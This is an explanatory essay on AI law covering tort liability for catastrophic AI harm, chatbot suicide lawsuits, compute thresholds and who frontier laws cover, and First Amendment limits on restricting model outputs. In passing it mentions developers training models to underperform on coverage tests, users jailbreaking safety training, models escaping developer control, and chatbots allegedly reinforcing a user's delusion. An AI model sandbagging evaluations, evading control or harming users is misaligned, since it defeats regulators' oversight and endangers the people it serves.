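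Trout's other proposal does not require a near miss. Developers above a certain computing threshold would pay the government a fee for each training run, based on its risk. Officials would set the fee by surveying independent experts and the developers themselves with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. It rewards answers that prove more common than the respondents predicted, which in theory makes honesty the best strategy if most others are honest. Because a developer has a reason to understate the danger, officials could exclude its answers when calculating its fee. The fees would help pay for safety research. Because developers would pay in advance, they would have a reason to reduce the risk even of a disaster that left no court to hold them liable. However, the fee would be only as accurate as the experts' guesses, and Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

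Another way to raise more money is to require AI companies to cover jointly any damages that one of them could not pay, as a proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests. Riskier companies would pay larger shares, perhaps based on their computing power and AI revenue. Each company would then have a reason to worry about its competitors' safety. The proposal would still not raise enough to cover the largest disasters. When a reader suggested a different form of shared liability, Weil estimated that it would increase the maximum payable harm by less than a factor of ten.

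### Causation, misuse and open models

A plaintiff has to connect the injury to a particular developer's conduct. This can be difficult even in small cases, since someone whose bank password is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI. Other companies may also have modified the model or built the product that the thief used.

Deliberate misuse further complicates liability. Most American courts hold a defendant liable for carelessly enabling someone else's crime if the crime was foreseeable, but they interpret "foreseeable" differently, and some have protected gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable shootings. AI developers make foreseeability easier for plaintiffs to prove when they publish warnings. In June 2026, as Ramakrishnan notes, OpenAI reported that one of its models could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. After such an attack, the company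 would find it hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

Strict liability for misuse faces stronger resistance. Courts seldom add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and van der Merwe and colleagues point out that courts usually do not hold manufacturers strictly liable once a dangerous object has left their control. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that teaches programming well enough for a beginner to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay for the theft, although the same lessons benefit many honest students. Since developers do not receive all of those benefits, they might withhold useful abilities to avoid paying for the crimes.

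Weil answers that governments should subsidize the benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes, instead of letting developers make others bear the risks. This is sound in theory, but it requires officials to identify the benefits and pay for them. Negligence law can take the benefits into account without a separate programme, because a jury may consider whether a precaution would have deprived the public of too much.

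Open models, whose developers publish the trained weights for anyone to download, pose a particular difficulty for liability. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot withdraw the model after an accident. The developer might also have to pay for harm from a use that earned it nothing. Heavy liability could therefore discourage open release, which lets outside researchers study models and reduces the power of a few large companies. Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists built a biological weapon with a modified version of one of its open models. But no court would make Meta pay if Chinese developers learned from the model and the added competition led OpenAI to rush out something dangerous. Weil wants liability to play the central role, but concludes that open release may need direct regulation.

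### The case for negligence

Most scholars of AI liability prefer some form of strict liability, products liability or vicarious liability, which makes one party answer for another's wrongs. Ramakrishnan defends negligence because foundation models, the general-purpose models behind most leading AI systems, do so many different things. Products liability may not cover a model that a company uses only internally, gives away or loses to thieves, whereas the duty of reasonable care in negligence covers all three cases.

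Ramakrishnan would still change the law in two ways. First, Ramakrishnan would have courts extend the duty of care to cases in which a model does something that would be a serious wrong if a person did it. Negligence rarely covers purely financial or emotional harm, so a customer defrauded by an AI sales agent might otherwise have no claim against its careless developer. Second, when a model clearly malfunctions, courts would let a jury infer carelessness from the model's behavior, so an injured person would not need costly expert evidence about how the developer trained it. This would remove some of the difficulty that led Weil to strict liability, though a jury could still decide that the developer had been careful.

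Weil's best argument against a negligence standard is that strict liability gives developers a reason to research better precautions, whereas a developer that only has to take reasonable care can stop once it has adopted the established ones. Strict liability also spares courts from deciding what reasonable care means in a field they barely understand.

Ramakrishnan also worries that any form of liability may discourage companies from investigating dangers or publishing what they find, because plaintiffs can use that evidence against them. This is a particular problem for Weil's proposed punitive damages, which depend on good estimates of how dangerous a model was. Weil's proposed compulsory insurance could help if insurers refused to cover companies that had not tested their models. Ramakrishnan would prefer government bodies or independent experts to check developers' work before harm occurs,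 with tort law as a backstop. Van der Merwe and colleagues took much the same position two years earlier, and Weil wrote *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* in reply.

Under either negligence or ordinary strict liability, victims cannot recover more than a company owns. The viable alternatives for the largest disasters are therefore punitive damages in smaller cases, payments in advance, and direct regulation. Punitive damages face the most obstacles in court.

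### Lawsuits over present harms

Most legal scholarship on AI liability has been about narrower systems, such as self-driving cars and medical devices. Its usual questions are whether software counts as a product, what makes a design defective and how to divide responsibility between a manufacturer and a driver or doctor. Many of these scholars also supported strict liability, so support for that part of Weil's proposal extends beyond people worried about extinction. The proposal is unusual because it would also make a company pay for a catastrophe that did not happen.

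The first large group of tort suits over foundation models has also concerned injuries to individuals. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* arose from the suicide of a teenager who had used the company's chatbots. In 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss the case, despite objections that included a free-speech defence. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it and four related cases from Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York.

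OpenAI faces similar claims. *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, concerns a minor's suicide, and plaintiffs filed seven more suits against the company there on a single day that November. In December, First County Bank sued the company over a man's killing of his mother, alleging that a chatbot had reinforced his delusion that she was plotting against him.

These plaintiffs' cases involve identifiable victims, records of conversations and defendants with money, so they do not need a theory about the far future. But settlements leave later courts few rulings to follow, and van der Merwe and colleagues had warned that tort law develops slowly because most viable claims settle.

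It is unclear how Weil's formula would treat such a death. If the precautions that stop a chatbot from encouraging suicide also make models less likely to defy their developers in more dangerous ways, the family should receive punitive damages for the wider risk. If those precautions only help in conversations about suicide, the family should receive little or nothing beyond the usual damages. Many jurors would find it hard to accept a formula that bases punitive damages on what an injury reveals about other dangers rather than on how terrible the injury was.

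### Bills and principles

Legislators have also concentrated on harms that have already occurred. California now prevents defendants from avoiding liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, and another California law lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. The AI LEAD Act, proposed in Congress, would create a federal right to sue AI developers, based on products liability principles. A Michigan bill would allow punitive damages for minors harmed by companion chatbots, and a Florida bill proposed up to $10,000 per violation. As Ramakrishnan describes them, none of these measures would charge a developer for the risk of a catastrophe that never occurred.

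California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require safety frameworks and incident reports from large developers. Courts often treat a breach of a safety statute as strong evidence of negligence if the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that followed. A developer that violated either law could therefore find a later negligence suit harder to defend.

*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar 2026) reports a three-round survey of 24 American specialists in AI technology and policy, conducted in early 2025. The participants thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years, and they became more doubtful about most of the 11 types of measure as the study went on. They saw the most promise in voluntary safety standards and in rewards for finding and disclosing risks. Ramakrishnan fears that liability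 will discourage investigation, and such rewards would counteract that effect.

Judges may get guidance sooner from the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and scholars whose summaries of the common law influence American courts. In October 2024 its council approved a project on civil liability for AI, in which Ramakrishnan is participating. The project draws its principles from existing tort doctrine, which makes negligence liability easier for courts to adopt than punitive damages for catastrophes that have not happened.

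## Compute thresholds and who the law should cover

Tort law applies to any developer that carelessly injures someone, but a safety statute has to specify in advance which developers must comply. A statute that covers too many will force students and small companies to write safety plans for harmless models, while one that covers too few may miss the most dangerous model. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a LawAI paper, warns that if the definition is vague, cautious companies will do more than the law requires, others will break it by accident, and more disputes over its scope will end up in court.

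Lawmakers have to compromise between the risks that worry them and what they can measure. They have mostly relied on compute thresholds, which trigger legal requirements based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that most risks rise gradually, while a threshold sharply divides developers who must comply from those who need not.

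*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a journal article that LawAI republished, explains why training compute looked like a good compromise. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and a developer cannot cut compute much without making the model worse. Developers estimate how much they will use when they plan a training run, and outsiders could check the amount afterwards from records such as cloud providers' bills. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Researchers estimate that Google's Gemini Ultra, a model near that level, cost between $70 million and $290 million to develop.

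### Calculating training compute

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Tokens are the pieces of text the model learns from, often words or parts of words. For each token, training uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to improve the model.

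PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports the European Commission's example of a language model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. These figures match the ones Microsoft published for Phi-3-mini, a small model from 2024.

6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 operations

The EU AI Act sets its threshold for the most advanced models at 10^25 training operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros). President Biden's 2023 executive order and California's SB 53 use 10^26, ten times as many.

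Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is much larger, with 405 billion parameters. By the same formula, it would pass 10^25 after about 4.1 trillion tokens and 10^26 after about 41 trillion. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, it was above 10^25, and no known model had yet passed 10^26.

The European Commission (2025) describes a second method, based on the chips a developer used. In one of its examples, a model with 1 billion parameters took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, or 6.5 × 10^23 operations, which is about 490 trillion operations per second for each chip. The model has about a quarter as many parameters as the first example but used nearly nine times the compute, so a law that counted only parameters would wrongly rank the first example higher.

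Developers also need to know which operations to count, and there is no agreed standard. Published estimates usually include only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. The EU AI Act also counts fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data, and the compute used to generate artificial training data. SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. A developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning would be over California's threshold, even if an estimate based only on pre-training put it below.

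### Other ways to define a frontier model

In August 2023, two months before Biden's order, LawAI's *Defining "Frontier AI"* (Van Arsdale and Frazier 2023) explained that Congress usually writes a broad definition and leaves an agency to make it precise. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* later compared several metrics such a definition could use.

| Basis | Main advantage | Main drawback |
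|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Developers can estimate it before training | It is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk |
| Capabilities | Better algorithms do not make it obsolete | Tests are unreliable and come after training |
| Risk | It can leave out capable but harmless models | Risk is even harder to measure than capability |
| Novelty | Models leave the category as regulators come to understand them | Somebody has to decide when a model is understood |
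| Deployment | The number of users suggests how far harm could spread | It reveals too little on its own |

Legal definitions based on compute, capabilities or risk differ in how early a developer can know whether the law applies, how reliably others can check, how well the definition holds up as technology changes, and how closely it tracks danger. Compute does well on the first two and poorly on the last two, while capabilities and risk do roughly the opposite.

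A capability test can show that a model can help with a biological weapon, but it can hardly prove that no user will ever get such help. A developer might also train a model to do badly on the tests that determine whether the law covers it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* therefore recommends using compute as a first filter, then running capability tests on the models above the threshold.

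The novelty option is based on the Toxic Substances Control Act. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of chemicals that companies have made in the United States, and a manufacturer needs permission to make any chemical not on it. An equivalent rule for AI would address the fear that a new model will have abilities nobody predicted. But two models are rarely identical the way two batches of a chemical are, so officials would have to decide how much testing a model needs before it no longer counts as new.

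Lawmakers can combine these elements, and small differences in wording can change which models a law covers. The California Senate's May 2024 version of SB 1047, an earlier safety bill, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations *or* expected to perform as well as a 10^26 model of 2024. The final version, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, covered new models trained with more than 10^26 operations *and* at a cost of over $100 million. If better algorithms later let a developer match that 2024 performance with 3 × 10^25 operations, only the May version would have covered the model. The final version would also have left out a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations if cheaper chips had brought its cost down to $60 million.

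### Whom the current laws cover

| Law | Training compute | Other tests | Who can change the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order (revoked in 2025) | Over 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Commerce Department |
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 | The Commission can add models below the line | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the main duties | Legislature |
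| New York RAISE Act | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the main duties | Legislature |
| Illinois SB 315 | Over 10^26 | Revenue over $500 million for the main duties | Legislature |

The state laws divide developers of frontier models into two groups. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires every developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish basic information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. Only "large frontier developers" must also publish and follow a safety framework and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

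A start-up with $50 million in revenue that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations would have only the lighter duties, even if it had raised billions from investors. A company with $20 billion in revenue would have no duties at all if it had trained its largest model with 9 × 10^25 operations. Revenue shows whether a company can afford lawyers and safety staff, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are.

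According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the first version of New York's RAISE Act applied to developers that spent more than $5 million on compute for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. The amended version uses California's revenue test instead. The text on the New York State Senate website exempts academic research at accredited colleges in the state. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

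Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bill goes further than the other two by requiring annual independent audits. The law takes effect on the same day as New York's, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does not require large developers to have a safety framework or an audit until 2028.

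The three states also define catastrophic risk in nearly the same way, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident involving, for example, a weapon of mass destruction or a model that escapes its developer's control. A single terrorist attack could reach that threshold, which is far below the ten million deaths in the definition Bliss cites.

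The EU's law covers more models. Under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Above 10^25, the law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and its provider must assess and reduce that risk. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that providers have two weeks to notify the Commission once a model meets that threshold or they expect it to.

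Providers can contest the classification, as Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission publishes guidelines on general purpose AI obligations* explains. A company that modifies someone else's model may become responsible for it if the changes take more than a third of the original training compute, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that keeping a model in-house may not avoid the rules. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million.

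The United States has no federal equivalent. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* states that the federal government does not regulate the development of frontier models, although the bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would place duties on large developers. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, wants Congress to stop legal definitions of frontier models from diverging further.

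Biden's order and the EU AI Act set these thresholds before LawAI's researchers published their two main papers on them. The researchers may have had more influence on how California plans to revise its definition. Each year, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change it, considering whether developers can tell before training that the law applies, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the result. LawAI's papers use similar criteria. Two of its staff had also sent comments on definitions to the expert group whose report the legislature cited when it passed SB 53. Their ideas could have reached the bill that way, but other researchers were recommending similar criteria.

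### When less training compute is enough

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute about every nine months. At that rate, the compute needed for a given level of performance falls tenfold in about two and a half years. A developer that needed 10^26 operations in January 2024 would need only 10^25 by mid-2026, and the state laws would not cover the new model.

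The compute used to train notable models also grew four- to fivefold each year between 2010 and May 2024, so a threshold that once covered only frontier models soon covers many ordinary ones. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the EU's 10^25 threshold within months. A fixed threshold can therefore cover too many models and too few at the same time.

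In an essay published by the AI company Cohere, Hooker (2024) questions whether larger models are always better and whether risk changes at any particular amount of compute. Hooker calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", in a passage that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies that compute only needs to select which models to test. Regulators would then use the test results to decide what a developer may do. This largely answers the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because those models would pass the tests. The proposal doesn't address dangerous models below the threshold, which nobody would have to test.

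Reasoning at run time makes such models more likely. Developers can improve a finished model's answers by having it work through a problem in many steps, or by generating many answers and choosing the best. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that this shift undermines laws that treat the scale of pre-training as the route to more advanced AI. In an illustration from *Beyond Training* (2026), a capability that would take 10^26 training operations takes only 10^24 with enough extra computation at run time. None of the threshold laws that paper examines places duties on run-time computation.

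SB 53 and the two laws modeled on it narrow the gap by counting reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to reason. Run-time computation also costs money every time someone uses the model, which discourages a company from providing it to millions of customers but does not deter a well-funded attacker who needs one good answer. Legislators cannot easily add a run-time threshold, because developers publish little about run-time compute and users can increase it themselves by asking the same question a thousand times.

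Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one, creates another gap because the small model can keep much of the larger one's ability while using far less training compute. The first version of the RAISE Act covered distilled models, but the final version does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The EU's rule on artificial training data may count the operations the larger model performs to produce examples, but these could be a small fraction of the operations used to train that model.

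### Regulating companies instead

All these techniques let a developer make a capable model without crossing the compute threshold, but they do little to hide the size of a large company. A 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, therefore proposes that a frontier AI law should cover the large businesses that develop the most powerful models. American law already regulates banks and insurers this way, partly because their risky products change too quickly for lawmakers to write rules about each one.

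Under this approach, a company could not avoid the law by splitting a training run or moving computation to run time. Regulators could also examine its security, internal use of AI and research as a whole. The weakness is that a small company not covered by the law might build a dangerous model, perhaps by distilling a competitor's.

In comments from April 2025 that LawAI published as their personal views, Mackenzie Arnold and Sarah Bernardo favored combining compute thresholds with other measures for the time being. They thought the ability to update a definition might be its most important feature. Under the state laws, a developer has the full duties only if it has both a frontier model and high revenue. This spares small developers but keeps the weakness of the compute test, because a company of any size is exempt until it trains a model using more than 10^26 operations.

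### Who has the authority to move the line

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* cites American export controls on supercomputers in the 1990s as a warning. The rules defined a supercomputer by a speed threshold, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon reached the threshold, so the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers. Eventually the measure itself became obsolete, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best.

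The European Commission can avoid the first problem by changing its threshold through a delegated act, which does not require a new law. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, but by April 2026 the Commission had not committed to one.

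American agencies have only the powers Congress gives them, and no statute gives any agency general authority over frontier models. Biden's order relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct industry to meet national defence needs and collect information about industry. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring developers to report their training plans, safety measures and test results. The act offered a plausible basis for requiring reports, but it does not create a licensing system for training AI models. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

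Export-control law gives the Commerce Department stronger powers, including the power to ban sales. The department used them in October 2023 to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, and skipped the usual 30-day wait before the rule took effect. But these powers apply to technology that goes to other countries or to foreigners, so they would not let the department stop an American company from training a dangerous model in the United States with chips it already owned.

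Even an agency with clear authority usually needs several months to several years to change a rule, because it must publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to them. White House review can add several more months. Congress could shorten the process by letting the agency change a threshold first and take comments afterwards.

Courts have also become less willing to accept agencies' views of their own powers. Under a doctrine called Chevron deference, federal courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended the doctrine in *Loper Bright* (2024), and judges now follow an agency's reading only if it persuades them.

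LawAI's paper illustrates the change with a dispute over electric motors. Congress had told the Energy Department to set efficiency standards for "small electric motors", and in 2010 the department decided that these included motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were not small. A court found the statute ambiguous and upheld the rule under Chevron. Today, a court could choose whichever definition it thought fitted the statute better. A law that mentioned "frontier models" without clearly telling an agency to define them would invite the same dispute.

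Congress can largely avoid this problem by expressly telling an agency to define the term. A narrow instruction, such as permission to update the number of operations, is the safest in court, but it would not let the agency switch to another measure if compute stopped being useful. A broad instruction would allow the switch but might not count as the clear permission from Congress that the major questions doctrine requires.

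The paper describes a hypothetical licensing law that requires the Commerce Department to set and update the "technical conditions" for a frontier model. For ten years the department uses a compute threshold. Then someone invents a powerful kind of AI that needs little training compute, and the department adds a capability test. A court might rule that Congress had never clearly approved this expansion, even though the law's flexible wording was meant to let the department respond to such surprises.

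Another limit is the nondelegation doctrine, which prevents Congress from handing its lawmaking power to an agency. Congress currently only has to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes for violating the doctrine only twice, both times in 1935. Justice Neil Gorsuch has argued for a stricter test that would let agencies fill in only the details. Under that test, Congress might have to explain what makes a model "frontier" before an agency could set a compute threshold.

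The best protection is therefore a statute that states its purpose, names the measures an agency may use and expressly allows the agency to replace them. The three state laws avoid most of this difficulty by leaving the definition to legislators, while officials can only recommend changes. This approach is secure in court, apart from free-speech objections, but legislators must vote on every update. California's first recommendations are due by January 2027.

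### Chips for Peace

A national threshold may encourage developers to train their models elsewhere. O'Keefe proposed "Chips for Peace" in 2024, naming it after Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology under international safeguards. LawAI counts the proposal among the main ideas of its Legal Frontiers team.

The United States and its allies would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing the benefits of safe systems with other countries, and working together to prevent non-members from undercutting either effort. Export controls on AI chips and limits on access to cloud computing could help prevent such undercutting. Other countries would have a reason to join because membership would bring benefits they could not easily obtain alone.

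*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes a similar argument that relies more directly on compute thresholds. Only participants in a common regulatory system would have access to the newest chips, and only developers that accepted oversight could carry out potentially risky training runs. The burden would fall on the handful of companies that can afford such runs, each of which carries out only one or two a year.

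The nuclear comparison is useful because both technologies depend on scarce physical inputs that governments can track. But a bomb needs a minimum amount of enriched uranium or plutonium, while the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Export controls may delay a country that wants to train a model with that capability, but it could eventually do so with fewer or older chips. The members would also have to agree on when to change their common threshold. The European Commission has found it difficult to decide when to change its own, even though it can do so alone.

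## First Amendment limits on regulating frontier AI

A safety law that covers the right developers can still fail in court because it restricts or compels speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars both the federal government and the states from abridging the freedom of speech. Many rules for frontier AI raise First Amendment questions because chatbots answer in words, some developers want to publish their models' weights, and a safety framework is a document that the law requires a company to write.

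The Legal Priorities Project's staff chose the First Amendment as one of their four subjects when they turned to American law. Free speech scholars had begun writing about AI long before them. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that lawyers had debated AI and free expression for more than a decade, and cites an article from 1992.

### How strictly courts review a law

Some laws burden speech without targeting it. A noise limit makes loud concerts harder to hold, but a band can play elsewhere or turn down the volume. A ban on punk rock would apply wherever the band played and at any volume. Courts are much more suspicious of the ban, which they would call content-based because it applies to some kinds of expression and not others.

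A content-based law can look like an ordinary business rule. California's SB 399 barred employers from punishing workers who skipped meetings held to communicate the employer's opinions on politics or religion. The state argued that the law did not implicate the First Amendment, but a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, disagreed in October 2026. Judge Tallman explained in *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta* (2026) that the law applied only when the employer had discussed certain topics. The panel therefore used the most demanding First Amendment test and kept the law blocked.

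Four tests matter most for AI:

| Test | When courts use it | What the government has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law targets speech for its content, or orders someone to say something specific | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored law |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law burdens speech only incidentally, for example by regulating a tool for speaking | An important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, and no much greater burden than necessary |
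| *Central Hudson* | The law regulates commercial speech, such as advertising | A substantial interest that the law directly advances, with no more regulation than necessary |
| *Zauderer* | The law makes a business disclose facts | The facts are uncontroversial, and the duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |

*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) says that laws rarely survive strict scrutiny. Most disclosure laws survive under *Zauderer*, so the outcome of a case can depend on which test the judge chooses.

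*Zauderer* (1985) concerned an Ohio lawyer whose advertisement told clients they would owe no legal fees if they lost. The Supreme Court let the state require a warning that they might still owe costs. Courts later applied the relaxed test from this case to warnings about cigarettes and sugar, and to labels showing where meat came from.

The Supreme Court narrowed that path in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required crisis pregnancy centers, which generally oppose abortion, to post notices that included information about state-funded abortions. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer*, partly because abortion is a controversial topic. Businesses have since argued that other subjects are controversial too. The Ninth Circuit upheld a warning about cell phone radiation in 2019, but courts have struck down cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and the food chemical acrylamide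 because scientists disagreed about the risk.

### Limits on what a model may produce

The most ambitious attempt to fit safety law into these categories is Salib's *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). Salib teaches law at the University of Houston and disclosed a second role as law and policy adviser to the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. The article begins by noting that developers train a generative model on data instead of writing its rules, and that nobody can read the resulting weights well enough to predict what the model will do. A regulator therefore has to test what the model produces and attach consequences to the results, which could range from a charge for each dangerous answer to a ban on release.

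If a model's outputs are protected speech, a law restricting dangerous outputs is content-based, because distinguishing instructions for making a toxin from harmless instructions requires reading them. Salib thinks a ban limited to the worst outputs, such as instructions for making the nerve agent VX, might survive strict scrutiny. But users regularly find prompts that get around a model's safety training. A model that readily helps with tear gas or rat poison might also help with VX if given a clever prompt, so an effective law would need a margin of safety that covered instructions for tear gas and rat poison too. Courts could easily find that this margin made the law too broad.

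Older exceptions for dangerous speech do not fit well either. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish advocacy of crime only if the speaker intends to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Safety rules need to take effect long before an attack is imminent, and developers usually don't intend their models to cause harm. In a 1997 case about a manual for contract killers, an appeals court let victims' families sue the publisher, but the publisher had conceded for purposes of the case that it meant to help criminals. A developer that trained its model to refuse requests for help with crimes could cite that training as evidence of the opposite intention.

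A narrow ban on detailed help with weapons of mass destruction would have a reasonable chance of surviving any First Amendment test. A broader rule's constitutionality depends on whether a chatbot's answer is anyone's protected speech.

### Salib's case that nobody is speaking

Salib considers each possible speaker in turn. Video game developers have First Amendment rights because they use games to convey ideas. In *Papers, Please*, the player works as a border guard for a totalitarian state, and the designer took care that the game would not praise totalitarianism. Developers of large language models, by contrast, want their models to discuss nearly anything, including subjects the developers know nothing about and opinions they reject. For example, GPT-4 could describe the mating habits of the western corn rootworm, but OpenAI's engineers presumably have no message to convey on that subject.

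In this view, users do not speak through the model either, because they ask it for something they haven't already thought of. The model has no constitutional rights. A company's speech rights come from the rights of the people in it, so it cannot claim a right that none of them has.

Other scholars reach the same conclusion for different reasons, and an essay in Lawfare groups their arguments as the "no-speech position". Mackenzie Austin and Max Levy rely on "speech certainty", the idea that people speak only if they know what they are saying as they say it. David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison argue that frontier models lack any intent to communicate.

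The argument about developers is vulnerable because American law does not always require a speaker to have one clear message. In *Hurley* (1995), the Supreme Court protected the organizers of a Boston parade even though they had combined many voices without editing them into a single theme. Developers also make more choices than the rootworm example suggests. They select training data, pay people to rate answers, and sometimes write principles for the model to follow. Salib replies that such training sets only general values. A model trained to be Buddhist would still talk about the weather and might prefer a different Beatle from its creator. This reply is more convincing for an answer about the Beatles than for a chatbot carefully trained to argue for Buddhism, and a court would have to decide where to draw the line between them.

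### Users' right to listen

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023) had already set out the main opposing view in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*. They compare an AI company to a newspaper publisher, which chooses reporters and procedures without writing every article. But they admit that this argument may extend protection too far, since a company's hiring decisions also influence what it says, and not all of those decisions are protected. Volokh repeated the comparison in a 2024 Lawfare essay that discussed Salib's argument by name.

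Volokh and colleagues put more weight on users. People have a right to receive ideas, even from sources that have no rights of their own. A ban on reading Aristotle, for example, would violate readers' rights even though he is dead. Volokh and colleagues imagine a state law against AI output that criticizes the government or discusses abortion or climate change. If nobody could challenge the law because the chatbot had no rights, the state could control a major source of political information. Users also write with AI, and courts already protect the use of tools that help people speak. Several appeals courts have recognized a right to film police officers in public, for instance, because people can then share the video.

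Salib accepts that users have First Amendment rights but thinks they are weaker than a speaker's. The main precedent is *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972). American professors had invited a Belgian Marxist to speak at Stanford, and the government refused him a visa under a statute that excluded advocates of world communism. He had no First Amendment rights because he was a foreigner abroad. The professors had an interest in hearing him, but the Supreme Court held that a "legitimate and bona fide" reason was enough to override it. If the same test applied to chatbots, regulators could easily justify a rule on weapons instructions that included a margin of safety.

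The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks the visa case depended on the government's special power over immigration. Salib responds with *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), another immigration case, in which the government tried to deport a foreign union organizer over communist publications. The Court strongly protected the organizer, who had speech rights because he lived in the United States. Salib also cites *Pell v. Procunier* (1974), which let California's prisons refuse journalists face-to-face interviews with particular prisoners.

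*Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) fits this theory less well. The Post Office had been holding back communist propaganda from abroad unless the addressee asked for it. The Supreme Court struck down that system based on the addressee's rights, even though a foreign government had sent the material. *Lamont* resembles a chatbot conversation more than a visa dispute does, because it concerns text that an American wants to read at home. In the same year as *Pell*, the Court also limited the censorship of prisoners' letters to protect the rights of the people they wrote to.

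The visa case also upheld a law that openly singled out a political opinion. A court that applied its test unchanged to AI might let a state forbid chatbots to defend communism. Salib notes that in some related cases about access to information, the Court has ruled out narrowly partisan or political restrictions. Judges could add that limit for AI, but a test that makes safety laws easy to defend would still leave governments plenty of room to censor what chatbots say about science, history or religion.

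The opposing theory also has a difficulty, because a person asking for help with a nerve agent is a listener too. Volokh and his co-authors chose political examples, where nearly everyone wants strong protection, but their principle would also subject a rule against weapons instructions to strict scrutiny unless courts developed an exception. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) raises a different objection, that a sound, such as a tree falling, does not become speech just because someone hears it. The paper still considers human speech protected when a person uses a model to amplify it.

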